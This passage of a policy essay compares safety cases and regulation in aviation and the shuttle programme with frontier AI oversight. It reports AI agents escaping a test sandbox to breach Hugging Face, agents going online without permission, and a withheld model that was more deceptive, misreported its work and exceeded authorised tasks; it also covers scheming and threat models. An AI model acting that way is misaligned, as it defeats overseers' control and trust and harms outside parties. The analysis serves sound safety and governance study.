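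AI developers have no 30-year record to rely on, only their own judgment about which parts of their work could be dangerous, and that judgment determines where they look for problems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) explained that the company had concentrated its monitoring on its largest reinforcement learning runs and the internal use of its best models, which it considered its riskiest work. The monitoring did not cover every run in which a model could use tools.

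In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking cybersecurity evaluations, which were not on the list of riskiest work. It was reasonable for OpenAI to start with the most dangerous runs, because its new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI had picked the two kinds of work on the list because they combined capable models with access to tools and networks, but the evaluations turned out to combine them too.

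### Confirmation bias, and how much evidence there is for it

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the format of a safety case makes its authors more likely to fool themselves. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will interpret doubtful evidence as support. Design engineers already believe in their designs, so safety engineers add something only when they look for ways the system could hurt people. She therefore wanted the safety case to try to show that the system is unsafe. Defenders of safety cases can reply that the reader is supposed to presume the system is dangerous until the author proves otherwise, but the author still has to argue that it is safe.

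The psychology behind her charge comes partly from two experiments in Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's *Reasons for Confidence* (1980). People answered two-choice general-knowledge questions and said how sure they were of each answer. In the first experiment, their confidence matched their accuracy much better when they had to list reasons for and against each option before choosing than when they did not. In the second, after choosing an answer, some people wrote down a reason for it, some a reason against it, and some one of each. Only writing down reasons against helped, apparently because people had already thought of the reasons in favour.

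If this holds for engineers, the length of a safety case doesn't show that its author's confidence is justified. Adding a fiftieth piece of supporting evidence would affect the author the way the supporting reason affected people in the experiment. Considering a single serious defeater might do more to correct the author's confidence.

Later research partly supports the finding. Hoch (1985) asked business students to predict how their own job searches would go. Students who first wrote down reasons why things might go badly made more accurate predictions, while writing down reasons why things might go well made no difference. The study usefully extends the finding to forecasts about matters the students cared about.

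Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) studied hindsight bias, the feeling that a known outcome was bound to happen. People found it easy to think of two ways events could have gone differently. Those asked for ten found it hard, and ended up more convinced that the outcome had been inevitable. A reviewer who demands a long list of defeaters from a tired team could have the same effect, since the team may take its difficulty in finding them as a sign that little is wrong with the system.

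Researchers also dispute how much overconfidence such experiments measure. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) argued that quiz writers favour questions with surprising answers, which mislead people who reason sensibly from what they know. Participants were overconfident by about 14 percentage points on a typical set of quiz questions, but showed almost no overconfidence on questions about randomly chosen German cities. This is reassuring about people's judgments of familiar things, but much less so about judgments of frontier AI, where each new model may break patterns that held for the last one.

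Pre-mortems make the same idea a routine in which team members imagine that their plan has already failed and write down why. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) found that this lowered people's confidence in a plan more than asking them for a critique or for pros and cons. They measured how far confidence fell, not whether it became more accurate, and lower confidence is an improvement only for people who were overconfident. The dissent reports in OpenAI's guidelines for training runs, which Mowshowitz lists as pre-mortems, are a version of the method.

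In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, three safety engineers at the University of York give the most careful answer to Leveson (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021). They reject some of the criticism of safety cases because it rests on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write them at the end of development. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk, and they concede that the evidence on whether safety cases do more good than harm is poor. The main study of the question relied on earlier literature and interviews with practitioners, and accounts of successful projects are "little more than detailed anecdotes".

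Habli and colleagues do not conclude from this that safety cases fail. Nobody has shown that most other safety methods work either, because accidents are rare and no company will pay to develop the same aircraft twice for a comparison. They want researchers to test rival explanations of what safety cases do, including some quite negative ones, against what happens in real projects. They sketch one such study, which would compare three ways of assuring aircraft software and track software-related safety events over five years, but they doubt that industry would fund it.

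So Leveson's mechanism is plausible and has some laboratory support, while her opponents have a great deal of professional experience. Neither side has accident counts to support its view. The practical remedy is easy enough to adopt anyway, as long as the author really searches for ways the system could fail. Changing the title is not enough. Anthropic already calls its documents risk reports, much as Haddon-Cave wanted, but most of the argument in them is still that harm is unlikely.

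### A case written after the decision

The RAF had been flying the Nimrod for decades before its safety case was written, so engineers could not have used the case to decide whether to build the aircraft. In his speech, Haddon-Cave called such exercises "archaeology", because they involve digging through old design documents to justify what already exists. He also repeated a list of traps from an article by Kelly, including the "apologetic safety case", which avoids awkward facts about a finished system so that its developers need not face a redesign they cannot afford.

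Rejecting a finished system is expensive, and people who have spent a lot on a project find reasons to continue it. Keil and colleagues (2000) ran matching experiments in Finland, the Netherlands and Singapore, in which participants decided whether to continue a troubled software project. The more money the project had already cost, the more willing they were to continue. Someone in that position who also has to write the safety case has strong reasons to want its conclusion to be true.

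Writing a safety case late is a fault of practice rather than of the method. Safety case guidance has recommended developing the case along with the system since at least 2000, when Bishop and Bloomfield gave this advice. It is unknown how often engineers follow it, and Habli and colleagues acknowledge that real safety case work seldom resembles its description in research papers.

Frontier AI developers have usually written their safety arguments late. David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's preparedness framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, resigned in 2026 and explained why in *The Atlantic*. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, quotes him as having led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch. A report released with a product may draw on months of testing, but its writers work for a company that has already paid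 for the training and hopes to ship. OpenAI's September guidelines try to fix this by asking for the documentation before a training run continues, though the run can still be the company's largest expense when somebody proposes stopping it.

### Budgets, deadlines and rivals

A retired senior officer told the Nimrod review that an officer who wanted promotion used to have to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 had to be on top of the budget. Haddon-Cave found that cuts and reorganisations had distracted the people in charge of the aircraft, and that for some of them managing airworthiness had become a part-time duty. He took this to be a main cause of the disaster. Aerossurance agrees with much of the review, but says its criticism of "business" principles, which the review also blames for the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, is not well justified. That doubt is reasonable, because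 most large organisations manage budgets without losing aircraft, and an inquiry that begins with a crash can easily overstate the role of budgets.

Robinson, who worked on safety at OpenAI, makes a similar complaint about the company. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* quotes him as writing that it "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks necessary. He wants AI laboratories to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that an ordinary human mistake cannot cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Robinson is a single, disillusioned witness, but few people can have known better how OpenAI's safety reports fitted into the launch schedule.

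Competition adds to the pressure because a careful company is at a disadvantage when its competitors carry on. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed common safety standards so that companies that take more precautions do not fall behind. They also propose capping how far an AI system may exceed human abilities, and raising the cap as confidence in safety techniques grows. The proposal does not specify who would enforce these rules.

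Commercial pressure can lead people to believe a weak argument, or to go ahead without believing it. Outsiders cannot tell which has happened, as Richard Feynman found when he investigated the space shuttle.

### A clean record read as proof

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. In an appendix to its report, he compared estimates of the chance that a flight would end in the loss of the vehicle and its crew. Working engineers put the chance at roughly 1 in 100, and NASA's managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' rate NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

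The estimates for the shuttle's main engines varied almost as widely:

| Who estimated | Chance of an engine failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA's own engineers at the Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Apart from management, the most optimistic estimate came from the company that built the engines, and the least optimistic from the outsider. Four opinions prove little about outsiders in general. The shuttle was lost on two of its 135 missions, or about 1 in 68, which is enough to tell which estimate for the whole vehicle was closer.

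The 24 successful flights before Challenger reassured managers, but that record, like those of AI deployments, was too short to distinguish well between the managers' and engineers' estimates of the risk. The chance of 24 successes in a row was about 79 percent at the engineers' estimated failure rate of 1 in 100 and more than 99.9 percent at the managers' rate, so the flights gave engineers little reason to revise their estimate.

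The flights did provide better evidence, but NASA misread it. On some of them, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets. On one flight the erosion had gone a third of the way to the depth at which a seal would fail, and officials described this as a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the seals were not designed to erode at all, so the damage showed that nobody understood them. NASA had treated unexplained damage as evidence of a safety margin. Investigators of such accidents call this the normalisation of deviance, and Haddon-Cave used the same term for the Nimrod's fuel leaks.

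A safety record also stops being relevant when conditions change. The Nimrods flew much more intensively from the late 1990s, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, and the ministry kept postponing their retirement while maintenance became harder. The thirty years without this kind of fire came when the aircraft were younger and doing easier work.

Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure and did not decide between them. The managers may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's perfection to keep the money coming, or they may have sincerely believed the figure, which would show an almost incredible failure to talk to their own engineers. Showing them the engineers' estimates could correct a mistaken belief but not a lack of candour.

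### What OpenAI believed in 2026 and what it later disclosed

OpenAI's 2026 incidents provide the best-documented comparison so far between an AI developer's trust in its safeguards and what those safeguards did. The company published much of the evidence in a technical report on 26 August.

Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI relied on sandboxing, which confines a model to a closed-off computing environment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that around late May an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents. The staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

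The activity that Hugging Face later reconstructed began on 9 July. Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July, and three days later OpenAI's agents also got into OpenAI's own internal systems. OpenAI conceded in its report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. In November, it concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

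The people on call in June had an ambiguous signal and reason to trust their safeguard, and that trust shaped how they interpreted the signal. Their judgment looks worse in hindsight than it was, since a busy security team dismisses many alerts and is usually right. Still, as with the shuttle's seals, something had happened that the design was supposed to rule out, and the staff judged it by the harm it had done so far.

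The public also had too favorable a view of OpenAI's record, because the company had not published all of it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that on 16 September the company described six previously unreported incidents. In one, from October 2025, a model under test uploaded a file to a public hosting service so that it could cite the file as a source. In another, from April 2026, an agent put files online to share them with other agents. Neither caused much harm, but anyone who took the quiet months before July as evidence that OpenAI's models stayed within bounds was relying on an incomplete record.

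California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports his claim that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping, while assuring the public that it tested them under strict controls and constant oversight. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri, who said that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports.

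IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* sets out two further allegations, which no court has yet tested:

- OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had told investigators of more than 80. This does not mean that there were 80 successful attacks.
- On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent again left its test environment. OpenAI's monitors caught this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

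The second allegation matters more for judging OpenAI's confidence in its safeguards. In August, OpenAI described a new procedure for the most serious alerts: staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the complaint is accurate, the first known test of the tightened arrangements took about two hours. OpenAI then paused training on its most capable models.

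OpenAI's decision of 27 June, at least, seems more likely to have been an honest mistake than bad faith. The breach left the company with a lawsuit and weeks of paused research, and it would have lost almost nothing by stopping one evaluation. This doesn't settle whether OpenAI knew its public assurances were false, as a lawyer for the state will want to show. Internal documents released at a trial could show what the company believed when it gave those assurances.

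### Going ahead without believing the argument

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in early 2025 that AI companies will probably proceed without a strong safety case, and that they could do so without believing anything false. He meant a "high-assurance" case, which would show that a company's total risk of causing an existential catastrophe over its lifetime is below something like 0.25 percent. He estimated that a company would have under a 20 percent chance of making such a case if, within four years, it built AI that outperforms top human experts.

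His reasons are partly technical. The company would have to protect its models from theft by the most capable states, which he thinks no company could do in time without severely reducing its productivity. It would also have to rule out scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. Even if all the evidence on scheming came out favourably and brought the probability down to 3 percent, which he considered optimistic, the company would still need a further twelvefold reduction to reach 0.25 percent. Safeguards that work even against a scheming model might achieve this, but he gave a 40 percent chance that no practical set of safeguards would achieve even a tenfold reduction. Help from AI systems might add the equivalent of six years of safety research, but most of it would come from systems that would need safety cases of their own.

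The rest of his argument is about incentives. A pause long enough to meet the standard would take many years and leave the company unable to compete seriously. He also thinks a relatively responsible company often *should* carry on, because it can use its position to reduce the danger from less careful rivals. He expects most companies would not pause even if they believed they were creating a 5 percent risk of catastrophe each year, though he thinks some would if they believed the risk was more than 50 percent.

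On this view, the company knows its safety case is weak and goes ahead anyway. Better checks would not change its mind, though they might give a government grounds to act. But overconfidence could still play a part in Greenblatt's account. The argument for going ahead works only for a company that really is more careful than the others, and he expects executives to be more optimistic than he is about how responsibly they run their companies. He also expects the leaders of less careful companies to reason the same way, though they can't all be more careful than the others.

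Events since then fit his forecast fairly well. In August OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Anthropic delayed the early training of new models by six weeks, though according to InfoCom it told reporters that the decision had nothing to do with any safety incident. These were real sacrifices, but they lasted weeks, and his standard would require years. He was less right about the companies' willingness to cooperate. He saw almost no public interest in it in 2025, but by late 2026 the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for a slower pace.

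### The model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

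This is the clearest evidence against the idea that developers always give in to commercial pressure. The company had a finished model and an upcoming developer conference, yet it believed its own bad test results. A company determined to release the model could have found an excuse, such as that the tests were unrealistic.

OpenAI gave up less by this decision than it might seem, though. Mowshowitz points out that the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, was less than a month old. OpenAI also hopes to reuse the same base model for future versions, so not all of the work would be lost. Altman played down the decision as a normal part of business, saying that users would not have liked the new model.

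OpenAI also faced a different challenge from the one that the Nimrod safety case team failed to meet. OpenAI's tests found a fault, and the company acted on it. People who write overconfident safety cases usually go wrong when their tests find nothing, or when a warning is small enough to explain away. Rejecting a model that visibly misbehaves tells us little about how much OpenAI trusts a clean result. According to Rai, Jain also said that the company sets a particularly high bar for models that it releases to users. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were mostly running on an internal research model with reduced safeguards, which no user had ever used.

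## Why regulators accept safety arguments too readily

OpenAI could decide whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra without asking any government, whereas companies in aviation, nuclear power and offshore oil have to persuade a regulator first. Although regulators have nothing invested in the product, they can be too easy to convince because they work from evidence the developer chose, seldom have enough staff to test it, and may hand part of the checking back to the company. They also hear complaints about delay at once, while the harm from a wrong approval may take years to appear.

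### What a regulator has to work with

A developer knows which tests it ran, which it abandoned and what its engineers argued about, but the regulator sees only the file the developer submits. Even a careful review that finds no flaws in that file gives no assurance about what the developer left out, perhaps unintentionally.

A regulator can demand more material only if its staff know what to ask for. Most people who understand a new technology well work for the companies that build it. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, which also owns almost 80 percent of the world's AI computing power.

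One common solution is delegation, in which the regulator authorises some of the company's own employees to check the work on its behalf. These employees have the expertise and see the whole record, but they share an employer, and probably many assumptions, with the people whose work they check, so they are likely to miss the same flaws.

Regulators also face the consequences of delay sooner than those of a wrongful approval. If a regulator holds up a product for six months, the company can estimate its losses that week and take the figure to a legislator. If the regulator wrongly approves a product with a 1 percent chance of disaster each year, there is about a 90 percent chance that no disaster happens in the first ten years, in which case the officials who approved it will seem to have judged well.

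The economist Milton Friedman made the opposite argument about medicines. He thought drug regulators were too slow because officials are publicly blamed for approving a harmful drug, while nobody can name the patients who died waiting for a good one. Both accounts can be right. Drug injuries often appear within a few years and in large enough numbers for doctors to trace them to the drug. Regulators get no such feedback about rare disasters, and much of the purpose of a safety case is to rule those out.

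Sometimes the pressure for speed comes from the law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, a 2018 act directed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, to streamline aircraft certification and reduce delays, partly by making full use of its power to delegate. Congress passed the act that October, the same month as the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX.

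### The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

That law came too late to affect the 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified in March 2017 as a new version of a 1967 design. Its larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down in certain conditions without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes the two crashes that followed. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, a faulty sensor made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times, and all 189 people on board died. The same fault caused an Ethiopian Airlines flight to crash in March 2019, killing 157 people.

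Most aviation authorities delegate some of their work. The Boeing unit authorised to act for the FAA had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). That report is by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel with members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The FAA began by delegating the acceptance of about 40 percent of the 737 MAX project's certification plans. It delegated more as the project went on, including safety documents about MCAS that it had at first kept. By 2016 Boeing's engineers were responsible for 87 percent of the certification, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

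The panel thought that even extensive delegation can be safe if the regulator stays closely involved, but that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently.

Several facts never reached the officials who needed them:

- **The redesign.** In March 2016 Boeing's managers gave MCAS more power to move the tail surface that pitches the aircraft up or down. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. According to the House committee, the officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.
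- **The hazard analysis.** Boeing sent the FAA a summary and kept the details, including important assumptions, in its internal documents. The summary also arrived too late to influence the design.
- **The simulator test.** In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Four of Boeing's authorised representatives knew about this, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. No rule required Boeing to share it.

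In 2013 Boeing employees planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the representatives who were supposed to act for the FAA agreed to the plan. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they perceived undue pressure.

A lack of information doesn't fully explain why the FAA accepted weak reasoning, because some of that reasoning rested on the agency's own guidance. Boeing assumed that pilots would correct a false MCAS activation within four seconds. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would have moved the tail surface only about one degree by then, which a pilot could easily overcome. The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming. The panel found no studies to support it, and NASA research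 had found that airline pilots took much longer to react.

Boeing also had to show that a hazardous MCAS failure had a probability of no more than one in ten million. To meet this limit, it multiplied the probability of the failure by a one in a thousand chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight range, which made the reported risk a thousand times smaller. The panel thought that the one in a thousand figure was meant for choosing flight tests, and observed that using it this way was not standard practice.

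The Department of Transportation's inspector general, whose office audits the FAA, concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. A regulator that checks only whether the applicant followed the process can therefore approve a dangerous aircraft.

The House committee went further and blamed regulatory capture, meaning that the FAA had come to serve the industry it regulated. Its report cites cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, including one about lightning protection on the 787. Democratic staff wrote the report, and an investigation that starts from two crashes will tend to find fault. But a draft survey of the FAA's own safety staff is consistent with the committee's view, since 43 percent of respondents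 thought the agency delegated too much.

### What changed after the crashes

After grounding the 737 MAX in March 2019, the FAA appointed an advisory board to review the redesigned MCAS separately from the office supervising Boeing. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), the board found the new design safe on condition that Boeing and the FAA completed further actions, such as an audit of Boeing's development process. Using separate reviewers was a sensible way to avoid repeating the first reviewers' mistakes, but investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests during recertification. Those tests measured how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure, which the original certification had misjudged.

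In 2020, Congress made it unlawful to put undue pressure on members of a company's authorised unit, and repealed two of the 2018 provisions that had pushed the FAA to delegate and hurry. Business Traveler USA's *Congress Passes FAA Management Reform* lists other changes: the FAA must approve each unit member directly and appoint its own safety advisers to work with them, and supervisors who interfere can face civil penalties. Manufacturers must also analyse the safety of design changes more comprehensively.

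The inspector general made 14 recommendations, and its website still lists two as open. One is to update the rule for new versions of old aircraft so that it deals properly with new technology. The international panel had found that Boeing and the FAA followed that rule for the 737 MAX, but that it didn't require them to examine how all the changes would interact.

In July 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing could again issue airworthiness certificates for all its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. These certificates are the last check on each finished aircraft and do not cover the approval of a design. The FAA had first let Boeing issue the certificates in alternate weeks, and over eight months it found comparable production quality whoever did the checking. That is a much better reason to delegate than the company's reputation, although both checkers may have overlooked the same defects. The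 FAA could make this comparison because Boeing builds many copies of the same aircraft, but nobody can do the same when approving a new design or a new AI model.

### Wilkinson's defence of a strong regulator

Peter Wilkinson regulated offshore oil and gas for Britain's Health and Safety Executive in the decade after Piper Alpha, and later led the design of Australia's offshore safety authority. In a 2011 review of Leveson's *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, he accepts that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. He says this is why the British and Australian systems put so much weight on rigorous challenge by a regulator, whose staff have had higher status and pay than their American counterparts. He thinks Leveson overlooked the regulator's role and relied too heavily on the Nimrod safety case, which he considers a badly flawed use of the method.

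Wilkinson also complains that Leveson gave no source for her claim that offshore oil and other industries with safety cases have had much higher accident rates. He cites a 2003 literature review by the Vectra Group, a consultancy, which found good support for the view that safety cases improve how companies identify and control hazards. For some companies, writing a safety case was the first time they had thought about their operations so systematically. He agrees with Leveson that rigorous studies are scarce. He helped to build the system he is defending, but he has also seen far more of it than most of its critics.

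Offshore operators in Britain and Australia cannot start work until the regulator has accepted their safety case, so the regulator can both challenge a weak argument and refuse it. The 737 MAX shows that the power to refuse is not enough. The FAA could have refused the certificate before March 2017, but the officials with that power did not know what MCAS could do. Wilkinson's defence therefore depends on a regulator that can get the facts and hire people able to argue with the company's engineers. Governments may find it especially hard to hire such people for frontier AI, because many of the researchers work for the companies being regulated.

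### Who checks an AI developer's argument, and who may refuse it

Laws on frontier AI can require a developer to publish its safety argument, let outsiders assess it, or get approval before acting on it. No law in the United States or the European Union requires government approval before a developer releases a frontier model.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Signatories agree to send the EU's AI Office a report before releasing each model, explaining why its risks are acceptable. This is the closest any of these measures comes to requiring a safety case. Signatories also promise to use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, such as when they cannot find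 a qualified one. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes outside evaluation in the EU as recommended but not required. The AI Office does not have to approve the report. The Commission can demand the withdrawal of a model later, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must also say how far outsiders took part in that assessment and report critical safety incidents to the state. As signed in 2025, the act did not require them to hire an auditor, because legislators had removed that requirement from an earlier draft. OpenAI's governance framework, published in May (OpenAI, 2026), cites this act and the EU Code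 as the emerging legal requirements it was meant to address.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It imposes similar duties to publish, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, and creates a state office to oversee developers. The bill the legislature first passed would also have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed that ban.

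On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that its text leaves open turning these steps into law.

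The accord has no penalties and does not require companies to publish the audit results, as PYMNTS reported in *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and the public may never see the findings. The auditor checks whether the company's controls work as intended. This is useful, but it would not reveal a danger that the controls were never designed to catch, much as compliance with the FAA's rules did not reveal the danger of MCAS.

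| Measure | Duty to publish | Assessment by outsiders | Who outside the company may refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Mainly a report to the AI Office | Signatories promise it, with exceptions | The Commission, after release |
| California's act, as signed | Yes | Not required, but the developer must disclose any | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from 2027 | Not required | Nobody |
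| White House Accord | No | Promised, by an auditor the company chooses | Nobody |

The American government also tests some models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Hatheway points out that this testing depends on voluntary agreements with developers and focuses on national security. In May the White House was considering a broader review of new models before release, but it would not necessarily have blocked any releases.

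By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three proposals to regulate AI, none of which is law. According to Transformer, a publication on AI policy, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would do so without setting binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

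A regulator that can only block a model has to find a reason to stop it, so if it has too few staff or acts too late, the release goes ahead. When a developer needs approval, the release waits until the regulator is satisfied. Only an approval requirement matches the starting assumption of a safety case, that a system is unsafe until its developer shows otherwise.

### The case against requiring approval

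Approval is expensive. The Vectra review that Wilkinson cites reported that some offshore companies doubted whether their safety cases were worth the cost, and that in one or two instances it might have made carrying on uneconomic. The largest AI developers could afford the paperwork, but smaller competitors might not be able to.

Delay is a stronger objection to independent review for AI than for aircraft. Boeing applied for its 737 MAX certificate in June 2012 and received it almost five years later, whereas OpenAI had planned to replace GPT-6 Astra after about a month. Even a three-month review would take longer than some models stay in use. It would also delay benefits, since defenders have used Anthropic's models to find tens of thousands of security flaws. But rapid releases leave outsiders little time to study each model, and a developer could make reviews easier by releasing fewer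 models.

The most serious objection is that nobody yet knows how to test these systems well enough to justify a verdict. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results become less accurate as evaluators move from single models to systems of many agents. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very hard to ensure that results are informative beyond the specific settings of the test. If an official test predicts behaviour poorly, a regulator that relies on it will reject some safe models and approve some dangerous ones. The public may then trust the approved models more than it would have without official approval.

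Supporters of approval can argue that a regulator doesn't need a perfect test to refuse a model, because it can refuse for lack of evidence. But if Greenblatt is right that companies will probably be unable to make a high-assurance case, a strict regulator would have to refuse every sufficiently advanced model, and a lenient one would approve arguments it knew were weak. Some people want regulators to refuse all such models, but anyone who disagrees has to say how much evidence would be enough, and the tests do not yet provide a good way to decide that.

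Hatheway replies to the worry about innovation by arguing that people adopt technology they trust, and cites a survey in which 54 percent of respondents were wary of AI. The survey is weak support because it does not show that independent testing would reassure them. Her argument about independence is better. The White House was considering a working group that would include industry executives, and she argues that companies should not help design their own oversight. An approval office could also come under industry influence, as the House committee believed the FAA had.

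Requiring companies by law to let outsiders assess their models would avoid many of these difficulties, because no official would have to certify that a model is safe. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, told NPR that the law should require third-party evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. He said the companies currently "have all the bargaining power". SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed to assess OpenAI's Astra model in five business days but got four. The voluntary standard it follows says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

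## Pre-registered evaluations

Internal and external evaluators alike make dozens of small decisions to turn a model's answers into a verdict about its safety. If they make those decisions after seeing the results, they can bias the verdict towards the one they hoped for. The usual remedy is pre-registration, in which the evaluator fixes and time-stamps the hypotheses, methods, thresholds and decision rules before anyone sees a result.

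### Changing the test after the results

Suppose a developer says that a model is safe to release if it solves fewer than 20 percent of a set of hacking exercises, and the model solves 11 out of 50, or 22 percent. The evaluator then notices that the solutions to two of those 11 had leaked onto the internet, and drops both exercises. The score is now 9 out of 48, just under 19 percent, and the model passes. Dropping leaked exercises is good practice, but the evaluator would probably not have looked for leaks if the first score had been 18 percent.

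The evaluator could also have stopped counting partial solutions, raised the threshold by arguing that the human baseline looked too low, or narrowed the claim to attackers with no special tools. A reader of the final report would see only a sensible method and a passing score.

Reporting only the most favourable of several analyses makes an evaluation less likely to catch a model that is over the threshold. If such a model has a 10 percent chance of passing any one reasonable analysis, a single analysis catches it nine times in ten. If the evaluator tries five analyses and reports the most favourable, the model's chance of passing rises to 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. Starting again from a 20 percent chance that the model is over the threshold, that chance is still 9.3 percent after it passes the best of five analyses, compared with 2.4 percent after it passes a single one. Five analyses of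 the same data overlap, so the true effect is smaller, but outsiders cannot tell how many analyses the evaluator tried.

### What a safety evaluation has to fix in advance

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out the most detailed protocol so far for pre-registering AI evaluations. It has six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. At the end of the third phase, the evaluators deposit their plan in a time-stamped repository, either publicly or for chosen reviewers only. At the end of the sixth, they file a final report that explains every departure from the plan. Departures are acceptable if explained, as are unplanned analyses.

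A safety evaluation needs to specify seven things in advance. The table shows them for a cyber evaluation, using invented figures, and compares them with the protocol's task lists.

| What to fix | In the cyber example | Where it comes in PREP-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model cannot raise a non-expert to apprentice level | Phase 1 |
| Tasks | 50 named exercises, and a rule for dropping a faulty one | Phase 2, but evaluators may still set exclusions in phase 5 |
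| Elicitation effort | Fine-tuning on demonstrations, a set list of tools, 20 staff days | Not in the task lists |
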